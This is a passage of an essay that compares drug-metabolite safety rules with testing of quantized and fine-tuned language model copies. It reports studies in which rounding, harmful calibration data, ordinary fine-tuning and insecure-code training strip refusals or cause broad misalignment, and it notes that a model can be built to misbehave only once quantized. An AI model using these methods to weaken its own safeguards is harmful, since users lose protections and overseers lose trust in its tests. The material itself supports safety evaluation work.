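Azilsartan medoxomil, a blood pressure drug that the FDA approved in 2011, did need such studies. The body converts it into azilsartan, the active compound, and then partly into a metabolite called M-II. M-II made up 31 percent of the drug-related material in human blood, while rats and dogs formed very little. The company gave M-II to rats and dogs for 13 weeks and studied its effects on reproduction. M-II damaged chromosomes in one laboratory test, although other tests for genetic damage were negative. The company therefore ran a 26-week cancer study in mice, at exposures averaging about 30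 times those in patients, and a two-year study in rats, at about 7 times. Neither found that M-II caused cancer. This was a lot of work for one inactive metabolite, but it was worth doing because people often take blood pressure drugs for decades.

Waiting too long can also delay a drug's approval. Luffer-Atlas and Atrakchi describe a drug whose developer found a major, very long-lived metabolite late in development. Animals made it too, but the company had characterised the metabolite too poorly to compare exposures or assess long-term safety in time. The company had to do further work in animals and people, which delayed the FDA's review and approval.

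### Objections to the rule

Critics of the 2002 proposal argued that toxicity depends on the absolute amount of a compound, which a percentage doesn't measure. If one drug has a daily dose of 1 gram and another has a daily dose of 1 milligram, a metabolite that accounts for 10 percent of the dose amounts to 100 milligrams for the first drug and 0.1 milligrams for the second. A percentage threshold treats both metabolites the same, even though there is a thousand times more of the first.

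The critics had some evidence that the size of the dose matters. Among drugs withdrawn because of rare and unpredictable reactions, more than 80 percent had daily doses above 200 milligrams. The reactive metabolite of paracetamol accounts for only about 8 percent of an ordinary dose, but in an overdose that can exceed a gram. For felbamate, an epilepsy drug whose metabolites may cause liver failure, the figure is about 6 percent, or 150 milligrams a day at a high dose. The critics proposed using fixed amounts instead of a percentage. They would investigate any metabolite that differs substantially from the parent drug and reaches 1 micromole per litre of blood plasma, and would identify any metabolite excreted at 10 milligrams a day or more. An EU committee on consumer safety has since proposed the same plasma concentration as an interim threshold for cosmetic ingredients that don't damage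 genes.

The objection is weaker against the FDA's full procedure than against the percentage alone. The 10 percent threshold only determines which metabolites are compared between people and animals, and that comparison does use amounts. The critics are right that a metabolite at 5 percent of a very large dose may still be missed. But their alternative would also rely on a metabolite's structure to judge how worried to be, and in the FDA's Case 3 the structure showed no sign of a problem.

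The rule is also of little use for reactive metabolites, which rarely build up in the blood. In rats given the diabetes drug empagliflozin, researchers found clear evidence that a reactive metabolite caused toxicity, but none of its direct products were in the blood. The ICH regulators accept that companies generally can't test reactive metabolites separately, and assume that they contribute to whatever toxicity the parent drug shows in animals. That is reasonable if the animals form the same reactive metabolite in similar amounts as humans do, but blood measurements can't confirm this. Around the time of the 2008 guidance, most drug companies began screening for reactive metabolites in the laboratory so that they could avoid the problem when choosing which compounds to develop.

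It is also unclear whether the rule prevents much harm. Drug developers often blame metabolites for unexpected toxicity, but the evidence rarely supports them. Ten years after the 2008 guidance, there were still few convincing examples of a stable metabolite in the blood causing a safety problem, and the guidance's effect on the safety of new drugs was hard to determine. The scarcity of examples is hard to interpret because a company that finds a harmful metabolite early may drop the drug before any patient is harmed and never publish the result. Luffer-Atlas and Atrakchi think the few public examples are enough to show that a metabolite can be toxic in its own right. They are probably right, but a few examples can't show whether 10 percent is a better threshold than 5 or 25.

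The guidance has at least made expectations clearer. Companies and regulators now argue less about which metabolites to characterise, and companies can usually address the question with better measurements instead of another animal study.

### The European approach to pesticides

Since 2013, EU law has required pesticide companies to compare how human and animal liver preparations process a new active substance. If a metabolite appears in the human preparation but not in the animal one, the company must explain it or do further tests. Unlike the FDA's guidance, this requirement is binding. Pesticide companies have much less human data than drug companies because they seldom give their products to volunteers.

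The law does not specify how to run the comparison. Hernandez‐Jerez, Adriaanse and colleagues (2021), in *Scientific Opinion of the Scientific Panel on Plant Protection Products*, advised the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to use whole liver cells from humans and from every species in the toxicity studies, usually rats, mice, dogs and rabbits. They recommended testing three concentrations at three time points, with three repeats of each combination, to avoid missing a metabolite that forms slowly or only at certain concentrations. That makes 27 incubations per species, or 135 for all five.

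They treat a metabolite as disproportionate if it is more than four times as abundant in human cells as in animal cells at any time point. This threshold comes from an existing safety margin. To set a safe level for people, EU regulators normally divide a dose that caused no harm in animals by 100, which already includes a factor of 4 for differences in how species absorb, process and excrete a chemical. A metabolite that is three times as abundant in human cells is therefore within the margin. For a drug, a threefold difference in blood exposure would usually mean that the animal studies were inadequate, although amounts in a dish and exposure in the blood are not directly comparable.

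The fourfold limit has a clearer rationale than the FDA's 10 percent because it corresponds to an allowance that the regulators have made. It also leads to a different response. If the animals made the metabolite but too little of it, Hernandez‐Jerez and colleagues would first divide the safe level by a further factor, which depends on the size of the difference. If that isn't suitable, as with a metabolite that only humans make, they would turn to computer predictions, data on similar chemicals and laboratory tests, with new animal studies as a last resort. Lowering the safe level is practical for a pesticide, which nobody needs to consume, but less so for a drug, because a patient needs to take enough for it to work.

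Regulators also disagree with using blood exposure as the only measure of a metabolite's importance, at least for pesticides. The Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues, an international expert group, considers a metabolite significant if it accounts for more than 10 percent of the dose that an animal receives or absorbs. In its 2025 report, the group advised against judging significance solely by the ratio of the metabolite's AUC to that of the parent or of all the radioactive material. EFSA agreed in its *Scientific support for preparing an EU position in the 57th session* (2026). A metabolite can exceed 10 percent of the radioactivity in the blood without accounting for 10 percent of the dose.

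The two measures gave very different results for M4. It made up 75 percent of the exposure in human blood, but researchers recovered only 12 percent of the dose as M4 in human urine and faeces. In monkeys, they recovered almost 18 percent of the dose as M4, although it made up only about a fifth of the exposure in blood. Monkeys evidently made plenty of M4 but cleared it faster than humans did. They would have looked like a good test species based on the share of the dose, but blood levels showed that patients had more M4 for longer. Blood exposure is probably the better guide for a compound that can damage DNA throughout the body, but the amount in urine may matter more for one that crystallises in the kidneys, as with SGX523.

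## Quantized copies and changes in refusal

A rule like the FDA's is useful for AI models only if evaluators know how far derivatives differ from their parent models. Quantized copies made by rounding alone are the simplest derivatives to study, because nobody has trained them on anything new. By 2024, researchers had found that rounding could raise or lower how often a model refuses, according to *Silent Alarm* (2026). Two audits from 2026 give a better idea of when this happens.

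### GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ

GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, is one of three formats that people often choose between when they download a quantized model. Its levels run from Q8_0 down to Q2_K, where the digit roughly indicates the bits per weight. Q4_K_M uses about 4.85 bits according to Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), and Q2_K about 2.5. The labels are a poor guide to the real size because the conversion program stores some parts of the model more precisely than others. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) measured two GGUF copies labelled as 3-bit and found that they stored 4.01 and 4.31 bits per weight.

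AWQ and GPTQ copies usually have a little over 4 bits per weight. Both methods run sample text, called calibration data, through the model before rounding. AWQ uses this data to choose which weights to protect from rounding error. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the error so far. Both methods are designed to keep the model's output close to the original, but neither prioritizes refusals.

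The choice of quantization method seems to matter less than expected for ordinary text. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* that the errors of different 3-bit and 4-bit methods were strongly correlated, so the copies tend to handle the same passages badly. Refusals are much less consistent across formats.

### Copies that write well but refuse less

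A team that quantizes a model will normally check that it still writes well, and may want to skip the safety tests if it does. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether this shortcut works. The study covers six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion parameters, in 51 pairs of model and format that include six baselines. Kadadekar scored each pair's text for coherence and similarity to reference answers. The safety tests included 100 plainly harmful requests and 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a request or pressure the model to get past its refusals.

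Kadadekar calls a copy a "hidden danger" if its text quality stayed within 2 points of the baseline, or improved, while its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. Nine copies met this definition, with refusal rates 12 to 68 points lower than the baseline. Seven of them were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies. The last column below gives the largest change in refusal for each format, as judged by a language model.

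| Format | Copies tested | Hidden dangers | Largest change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

Refusal rates depended on more than the number of bits per weight. The Q3_K_S copies had fewer bits per weight than the AWQ and GPTQ copies but kept far more of their refusals. The Q4_K_M copy of Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, refused 90.5 percent of the time and the AWQ copy only 31.8 percent, although the two differ by less than one bit per weight. Kadadekar nevertheless rejected one of the six Q4_K_M copies after further checks, and doesn't recommend the format as safe for every model.

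The GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B did worst, with its refusal rate falling from 93.6 to 25.5 percent while one of its text-quality scores rose by 8.5 points. Banterhearts, which reports on the same 51 pairs, attributes the higher score to the copy writing full answers where the parent had given short refusals. That explanation can be right only if the quality test included prompts that the parent refused.

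The 68-point fall is probably an overestimate. It comes from a program that searches each answer for typical refusal phrases, and the damaged copies often refused in unusual words. The fall was 44 points when measured by the judge model, which read the answers. For the GPTQ copy of another model, phi-2, the program found refusals in 3.2 percent of answers and the judge in 41.9 percent. Four of the nine hidden dangers lost less than 18.3 points, the smallest change Banterhearts thinks the tests can reliably detect. Two more, the AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B, lost only slightly more than that. The other three lost more than 55 points as measured by the phrase search. Using a second judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, did not change any of the nine classifications, but no person checked the labels.

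Kadadekar also checked whether text quality could roughly indicate safety, by correlating every quality measure with every safety measure across each model's copies. This gave 36 pairings per model, and in every pairing the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. A higher quality score might therefore mean more refusals in one model and fewer in another, so a team with a new model would not know which to expect.

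A related problem is that the copy with the lowest perplexity, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, may not be the safest. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of reducing both a model's weights and its intermediate calculations to 4 bits. With Llama-3.1-8B, the copy with the lowest perplexity (8.29) scored 57.5 on a safety test, compared with 62.6 for the parent. The paper's own method produced a copy with slightly higher perplexity (8.41) but a better safety score of 60.1. The safety test was multiple-choice, so it measured whether the model could pick out a safe answer, not whether it would refuse a harmful request.

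### An index based on how refusals begin

Kadadekar noticed that copies that refused less often also worded their refusals less consistently. A parent may open most of its refusals with the same phrase, while a damaged copy uses many different openings and writes longer refusals. The Refusal Template Stability Index combines four measurements: the share of refusals with the most common opening, the share with an opening that occurs only once, how evenly the openings are spread, and the average length of a refusal.

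For each measurement, Kadadekar takes the size of the change from the baseline and rescales it so that the smallest change in the study counts as 0 and the largest as 1. The index is then a weighted sum,

RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

where φ₁ to φ₄ are the rescaled changes. Each weight w is proportional to how strongly that measurement correlated with the loss of refusals. Copies below 0.10 count as low risk, which included 23 of the 45 copies. All nine hidden dangers scored higher, as did a tenth copy that narrowly missed the definition because its text quality had fallen by slightly more than 2 points.

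Because the scale depends on the copies in the study, the index needs recalibrating before anyone uses it elsewhere. Suppose the changes in one measurement ranged from 0 to 40 points. A copy that changed by 6 points would score 0.15. If the largest change in another study were 80 points, the same 6-point change would score only 0.075. If the ranges of all four measurements widened in this way, a copy's rating could go from suspicious to low risk without any change in its behavior.

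The weights and the 0.10 cutoff also come from the 45 copies that Kadadekar used to judge the index. As a check, Kadadekar left out one copy at a time, recalculated the weights and scales from the other 44, and scored the one left out. The index still caught all ten, but this check kept the same four measurements and cutoff. Even a perfect result on ten copies is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72 percent.

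The index also saves little work compared with a direct test. Calculating it requires the copy's refusals, so someone has to give the copy harmful prompts first. Most of the work of a direct test is then done, and the obvious next step is to count the refusals.

### A paired test with an 8-bit control

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) covered only three models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, but took more care to separate real changes from chance. Kaya gave the original and the quantized copy the same prompts, and treated two versions as equivalent only if the 90 percent interval for the difference in their rates lay within 5 percentage points of zero. An 8-bit copy served as a control, because rounding to 8 bits hardly affects how well a model predicts text.

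In the 8-bit control, only 7 to 35 percent of replies, depending on the model, matched the original's word for word. A judge model changed its verdict on 3 to 10 percent of the prompts, but the changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, leaving the overall refusal rate within 1.2 points of the original. A tester who saw only the prompts where the verdict changed might have concluded that 8-bit rounding damages safety. The difference in the overall rate is the relevant measure, and an audit that counts only lost refusals will exaggerate it.

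In the first test, Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful content 24.2 percent of the time, compared with 18.0 percent for the original. The judge's verdicts on the two versions differed for 101 prompts. It found only the copy's reply harmful on 68 of them and only the original's on 33, a split too uneven to be likely by chance.

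Kaya also labelled a sample of the replies by hand, without knowing which version had written them, and estimated a rise of 19.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from 6 to 33 points. The judge had tended to miss replies that began to comply just before the length limit cut them off. Both methods indicate that the copy was easier to push into harmful replies, but how much easier is unclear.

The other two models showed no significant change in this test. Based on the judge's labels, both were equivalent to their originals within the 5-point margin. The hand labels covered fewer replies, and their intervals were too wide to confirm this. Many audits of quantized models report only that they found no difference, which is much weaker evidence than showing that any difference is small.

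The second test used jailbreak prompts and let the model begin its own reply. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 percent of 400 prompts, compared with 45.0 percent for the original. Kaya had first seen this drop on 200 other prompts and used these 400 to check it. The check was useful for Qwen3-4B, whose 4-bit copy had complied 10 percentage points more often than the original on the first 200 prompts. On the 400 new ones, the difference was only 3.8 points, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

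Fewer jailbreaks succeeded against the Llama copy, but it had not become better at recognising harm. It also refused 15.2 percent of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 9.5 percent. Kaya had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it suggests that tests of copies should also include harmless prompts.

### The effect of the particular rounding error

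Rounding to 4 bits changes almost every weight slightly. Refusal may be so fragile that any change of this size would push a given model in the same direction. Testers could then measure the effect once for each model and apply the result to all of its 4-bit copies. Alternatively, the effect may depend on the particular errors that a conversion program makes.

To tell these apart, Kaya built versions of each model with errors of the same size but a different pattern. In the earlier example, the weights 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and −0.04 rounded to 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0, so the rounding errors were 0, +0.01, −0.02 and +0.04. Subtracting these errors from the original weights instead of adding them gives the mirror image 0.70, −0.32, 0.14 and −0.08. Shuffling the errors before adding them might give 0.74, −0.31, 0.13 and −0.06. In each case the weights move by the same total amount. For each of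 the two models that had changed, Kaya made one mirror image, three shuffled versions and three with random errors, as well as versions with half and twice the real error.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B: harmful continuations (points) | Llama-3.2-3B: jailbreak compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror image of the rounding error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six shuffled and random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |
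| Half the rounding error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Twice the rounding error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The effects of the shuffled and random versions averaged close to zero, so errors of this size do not have a consistent effect in themselves. Reversing the real error reversed the direction of the estimated effect in both models. Neither copy with the reversed error differed significantly from the original model, but both differed clearly from the real copy. A larger dose of the real error had a larger effect, and toxicologists look for the same kind of dose response when they suspect a compound has caused damage.

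The averages hide some large individual changes. Among the six shuffled and random versions of Llama-3.2-3B, the effect ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points. The three shuffled versions alone averaged nearly half of the real effect, so some of that effect may reflect a general tendency of the model. Six versions are too few to settle this, but they show that errors of this size can move refusal by several points in either direction.

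The half-error version of Llama-3.2-3B suggests that quality checks can miss changes in refusal. Its ability to predict text had barely changed, probably by too little for a perplexity check to detect, but its compliance rate on jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points.

Different 4-bit methods also gave different results for the same model. An AWQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B showed nearly the same rise in harmful continuations as the ordinary 4-bit copy, but an AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B did not show the fall in jailbreak compliance. Neither model's Q4_K_M copy showed a significant change. Bits per weight don't explain this, because another copy of Qwen2.5-3B with the same 5 bits per weight did change.

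### Why the audits disagree

Kadadekar and Kaya both found little change in Q4_K_M copies, and both found that measures of general quality could miss a change in refusal. Both also looked for a quicker warning sign inside the models, using the finding that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's internal activity. In Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies, this direction was almost the same as in the originals, even when the copies had lost most of their refusals. Kaya found that rounding shifted the models' internal activity along this direction, but this also happened in copies whose behaviour had not changed.

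Their results for Llama-3.2-3B conflict. Kadadekar found that the GPTQ copy refused 21 points less often than the original, and the AWQ copy 23 points less. In Kaya's jailbreak test, a GPTQ copy complied 5 points less often than the original, and an AWQ copy about as often. The prompts and the ways of counting refusals differed, which might explain part of the gap, but so did the copies. Two programs can make AWQ copies of the same model but round the weights differently, for example because they use different calibration data. If the direction of the effect depends on the exact rounding errors, as Kaya's experiment indicates, two people can test "the AWQ version" of one model and correctly report different results.

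AWQ copies did much better in a larger experiment. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, collected about 322,000 responses from nine models. The 4-bit AWQ copies of seven models were no easier to attack than the originals. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safeguards before quantization. The share of successful attacks on it rose from 18.5 to 36.0 percent. These results are hard to reconcile with Kadadekar's, in which all five AWQ copies refused less often. The choice of models, the copies or the scoring could explain the difference.

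Prasad and Pal found a larger risk in the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At the highest setting, the more vulnerable models switched between complying and refusing on as many as 53 percent of prompts, even though the average rate changed only modestly. An auditor who takes one answer per prompt could easily mistake this for an effect of quantization.

An unfair baseline can have a similar result. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that harmful requests succeeded against Llama-2-7B 0.3 percent of the time before quantization and 42.4 percent after 4-bit AWQ. But they tested the AWQ copy with altered sampling settings, and the original model already complied 29.8 percent of the time with those settings. When both models use the same settings, the increase is about 13 points, which is still substantial.

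In a more striking experiment, they compressed Llama-2-7B to 4 bits with AQLM, a method that also trains the model while compressing it, using only ten calibration examples. A copy made with harmless examples complied with 18.5 percent of harmful requests, compared with 77.4 percent for one made with harmful examples. The copies kept most of their conversational ability. Some of the damage to refusal probably comes from the training, so the result is partly about fine-tuning. Still, the method's name and number of bits leave out the calibration data, which can greatly affect refusal.

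In *Jagged Robustness*, the AWQ copy of Qwen3-4B complied with harmful requests 3.7 percentage points less often than the original, while the other 4-bit copy complied 4.3 points more often. On 300 prompts, these are differences of 11 and 13 answers, which could be chance. The 4-bit copy of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B appeared to change far more, with compliance rising from 57 to 78 percent. But 42 percent of its replies were incoherent, with the model repeating itself, so refusing less often did not necessarily make it more useful to someone with bad intentions.

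### Larger models

Neither Kadadekar nor Kaya tested a model above 8 billion parameters, and many of the models companies deploy are much larger. Quantization may affect larger models less, since earlier research summarised in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) found that they behave more consistently than small models across quantization methods. Most of that research covered only English.

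Ferrara tested GGUF copies of two larger models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B. On the refusal tests, the Qwen copy with 5.2 bits per weight did about as well as the original, and even the one with 2.8 bits lost less than 3 points. In the main test, Ferrara asked each model to continue an article that opened with a stereotype and counted how often it challenged, corrected or declined the stereotype. Compared with the original models, this rate fell by at most about one point in copies with 4 or more bits per weight, but by 25 to 54 points in copies with 2.8 bits or fewer.

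Some of the compressed Qwen copies had largely stopped writing and repeated the opening, which accounts for much of their fall. Gemma at 2.2 bits kept writing but often endorsed the stereotype. Its rate of rejecting stereotypes was 28 points lower than the original's, but its rate of refusing harmful requests was only 6 points lower, so a tester who checked only refusals would have seen a fairly small problem.

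These results suggest that GGUF copies of large models are fairly safe at about 4 bits and above, but they cover only two model families. They don't show whether AWQ and GPTQ copies of large models lose refusals as Kadadekar's copies of small models did. Ferrara also did not repeat Kaya's experiment with shuffled errors, so the pattern of rounding may still matter in larger models.

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) found that size gave only partial protection. They quantized the key-value cache instead of the weights. This cache is the temporary record a model keeps of the conversation so far, and server operators quantize it to save memory. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B complied with 15 percent of the harmful requests it had previously refused, although its perplexity rose by only 3 percent. The larger Mistral-Small-24B was still safe at that precision,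 but at 2 bits even the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 lost 98 percent of its refusals.

Refusals collapsed at very different precisions in models of similar size. Qwen-2.5-7B failed at 6 bits, while Gemma-2-9B was safe down to 3 bits but lost 92 percent of its refusals at 2 bits. Xu and colleagues counted refusals that turned into compliance but not the reverse, so the smaller figures may overstate the net change, though chance could not explain losses of over 90 percent.

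### What a test of the parent covers

Regulators can often rely on a parent drug's tests for a metabolite once they know that the test animals had enough exposure to the metabolite. Quantized copies have no equally simple measure, so a developer who wants to rely on the parent model's tests has to compare the copy directly with the parent. Neither the number of bits per weight nor general quality is enough, because copies with the same number of bits can behave differently, and a copy can write as well as its parent while refusing far less.

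Kaya's design is a good model for that comparison. The tester gives both versions the same harmful and harmless prompts, includes an 8-bit copy as a control, and decides in advance how large a difference would matter. The test needs enough prompts for that margin, and a few hundred may be too few. The tester should also use the sampling settings people will use, and take several answers per prompt if those settings involve much randomness.

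The work is manageable for a developer. Kaya ran the entire study, including the artificial versions, on one Apple computer with 16 gigabytes of memory in about 108 hours. Larger models need bigger machines, but a developer who has just trained one will have them. Developers could reasonably start with the few formats that most people download and publish those copies with their test results.

Such a result would apply only to the copies the developer tested. A volunteer who makes another 4-bit copy with a different program introduces different rounding errors, and quantizing a fine-tuned model adds rounding errors to the changes made by fine-tuning. An operator who compresses the cache can alter the behaviour of a copy that passed every test. People can also deliberately build a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized.

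A short check may be enough for 8-bit copies. None of Kaya's differed significantly from its original once the analysis allowed for the number of tests, and Kadadekar's Q8_0 copies changed by less than 3 points. Q4_K_M also did well in both studies, but on at most eight models, all of them small. AWQ and GPTQ copies need a full comparison, at least for small models, because their results range from no detectable change to the loss of most refusals.

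## Fine-tuned copies and the loss of safety training

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights to teach it a new task, whereas rounding changes them as a side effect of saving memory. The developer therefore expects the fine-tuned model to behave differently on that task. But it may also start to answer requests that the parent model refused, even if the new training data contains nothing harmful.

### The first results, from 2023

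In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, on public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. They used two text-only datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, for both models, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about images, for Llama alone. Each fine-tuning run went through its dataset once, and the Llama runs used the officially recommended settings.

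They then sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the percentage of answers that scored 5.

| Model | Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
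| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0 | 18.8 |

Both fine-tuned models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests, whichever dataset they were trained on. A short safety test that left out those categories would have understated the change. Mixing examples of refusals into the training data helped, but only up to a point. With 250 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training on Alpaca fell from 31.8 to 21.8 percent, and with 1,000 it was 22.1 percent.

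### Why refusals are so easy to lose

Those models are now three years old, but newer ones have the same weakness. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on between 100 and 5,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly. They measured how often each copy complied with harmful requests from Qi and colleagues' benchmark, and reran tests of general knowledge. These are their results for Llama fine-tuned on Alpaca, in percent.

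| Type of fine-tuning | Examples | Harmful compliance | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the parent) | 0 | 6.2 | 68.6 |
| Full | 100 | 75.4 | 55.0 |
| Full | 5,000 | 71.2 | 28.0 |
| LoRA | 100 | 2.4 | 68.2 |
| LoRA | 5,000 | 44.8 | 65.3 |

Full fine-tuning with these settings badly damaged the model's general ability. MMLU questions have four options, so a score of 28 is close to guessing, and nobody would knowingly release such a copy. The LoRA copy trained on 5,000 examples is more worrying in practice because it lost only about 3 points on MMLU, and its maker could easily take it for a success.

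Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning leaves a model able to recognise harmful requests but breaks the link between recognising them and refusing. To test this, they looked at which words the model favoured at each layer just before it began to answer. In the fine-tuned copy, the preference for refusal words still grew through the middle and late layers, but the preference for compliant words grew earlier and ended up stronger. Ten examples of refusals were enough to reduce harmful compliance to zero in copies trained on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough in copies trained on 5,000. A model that had forgotten what a harmful request looks like would probably need more examples.

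Some of their other evidence is weaker. When they copied the final layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, 97 percent of the preference for refusing came back. But the final layer's activity almost completely determines the next word, so copying it had to restore the preference. Making every answer start with an apology also cut harmful compliance, in one version from 59.6 to 2.1 percent. But an apology might make a model refuse harmless requests too, in which case the drop is weak evidence about what the model recognises.

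Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, offer a different but compatible explanation, which is that refusals are formulaic. About half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful requests began with the same five words, whereas the most common opening accounted for about 1 percent of its answers to ordinary requests. A model can learn a stock phrase quickly, but further training can also overwrite it quickly.

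To test this, the researchers took three models without safety training and trained each on 9,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe answers. In one version the safe answers were stock refusals, and in another they explained what was wrong with the specific request. The researchers then trained every model on 10,000 more harmless examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers before and after this second round of training.

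| Model | Stock refusals | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 → 74.8 | 28.8 → 58.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9 → 86.5 | 10.5 → 70.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9 → 79.8 | 35.1 → 60.6 |

The models that had learned explanations ended up safer in all three cases, but they were also safer to begin with, so this doesn't quite show that the effect of explanations lasts longer. Only Llama's rate of harmful answers rose much less with explanations (by 26 points instead of 38). Mistral's rose by about 60 points either way, and Qwen's rose slightly more with explanations. By the end, all six versions gave harmful answers most of the time, so even models with better safety training need to be tested after fine-tuning.

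### Scoring individual training examples

Some harmless examples do far more damage than others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, estimate each example's damage before training. They first find the directions in which a model's weights move when it becomes more harmful and when it becomes safer. An example's risk score depends on how much further it would push the weights in the harmful direction than in the safe one.

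They ranked the examples in Dolly and Alpaca by this score, took five groups of 1,000 from different points in the ranking, and fine-tuned a separate copy on each group. For Dolly, the percentages of harmful requests that succeeded were as follows.

| Parent model | Riskiest group | Second | Third | Fourth | Safest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8 | 57.3 | 37.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
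| Llama-2-7B | 45.3 | 14.7 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

All fifteen copies had the same amount of training on data from the same public collection, and a person skimming the five groups might not notice any difference in risk. The scores ranked the groups correctly in 10 of 12 experiments, while five older ranking methods mostly failed.

Scores from one model also ranked the examples correctly for another, but they did not predict how much damage fine-tuning would do. When Wang and colleagues used Qwen's scores to choose data for Llama, the group rated safest still produced a copy that complied with 28 percent of harmful requests, compared with under 5 percent when they used Llama's own scores.

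In the same study, the weights of Qwen3-8B first moved a long way in the harmful direction during training, while a measure of safety fell only from 5 to 4. The weights then moved more slowly, but the measure dropped below 1. A developer who tested the copy only partway through training would have missed most of the loss of safety.

Guo and colleagues got a less encouraging result from choosing examples. They used two older ranking methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples that should have done the least damage. Full fine-tuning on these still raised Llama's harmful compliance to 53 percent with one method and 67 percent with the other, compared with 76 percent for random examples. The training settings may explain much of the gap between the two studies. Wang and colleagues mostly used LoRA, and when they tried full fine-tuning, they changed the weights in steps a tenth as large as Guo's.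 With full fine-tuning at that setting, even the riskiest group of examples produced a copy that complied only 11 percent of the time.

### Fine-tunes that stayed safe

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) object in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that most experiments in this field choose their training settings arbitrarily. A company would normally keep training a model until it did well on its intended task. Their team, at Canada's National Research Council, fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets, using four LoRA settings for each pairing, for a total of 80 runs. Four of the datasets, covering school mathematics, science and reading comprehension, had answers a program could check.

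On those four datasets, harmful answers generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the data and then less common. After five passes, when the models were usually best at their tasks, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as their parents. Qwen3-4B had become safer, and only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, was less safe on average. This is good evidence that fine-tuning does not have to damage refusals. It also means a test after the first pass can give a very different result from a test of the copy that people will use.

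The team also found a measurement problem. Models trained to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter sometimes answered harmful requests the same way. Llama Guard, the program that judged the answers, marked many of these as unsafe, even though a reply of "B" to a request for a bomb recipe gives no useful information. Such errors may explain some of the safety loss that other studies report, but they can't explain copies that write full, harmful answers.

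*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) compared several low-compute fine-tuning methods and also found that some copies became safer and others less safe. Of the model families it tested, only Gemma became significantly less safe on average.

### Emergent misalignment

In all of these experiments, the tester knew what to look for. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a change that an ordinary refusal test would miss, and they have since published a fuller account in Nature, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with programming, each answered with code that had a security flaw the answer didn't mention. As expected, the resulting copy wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time.

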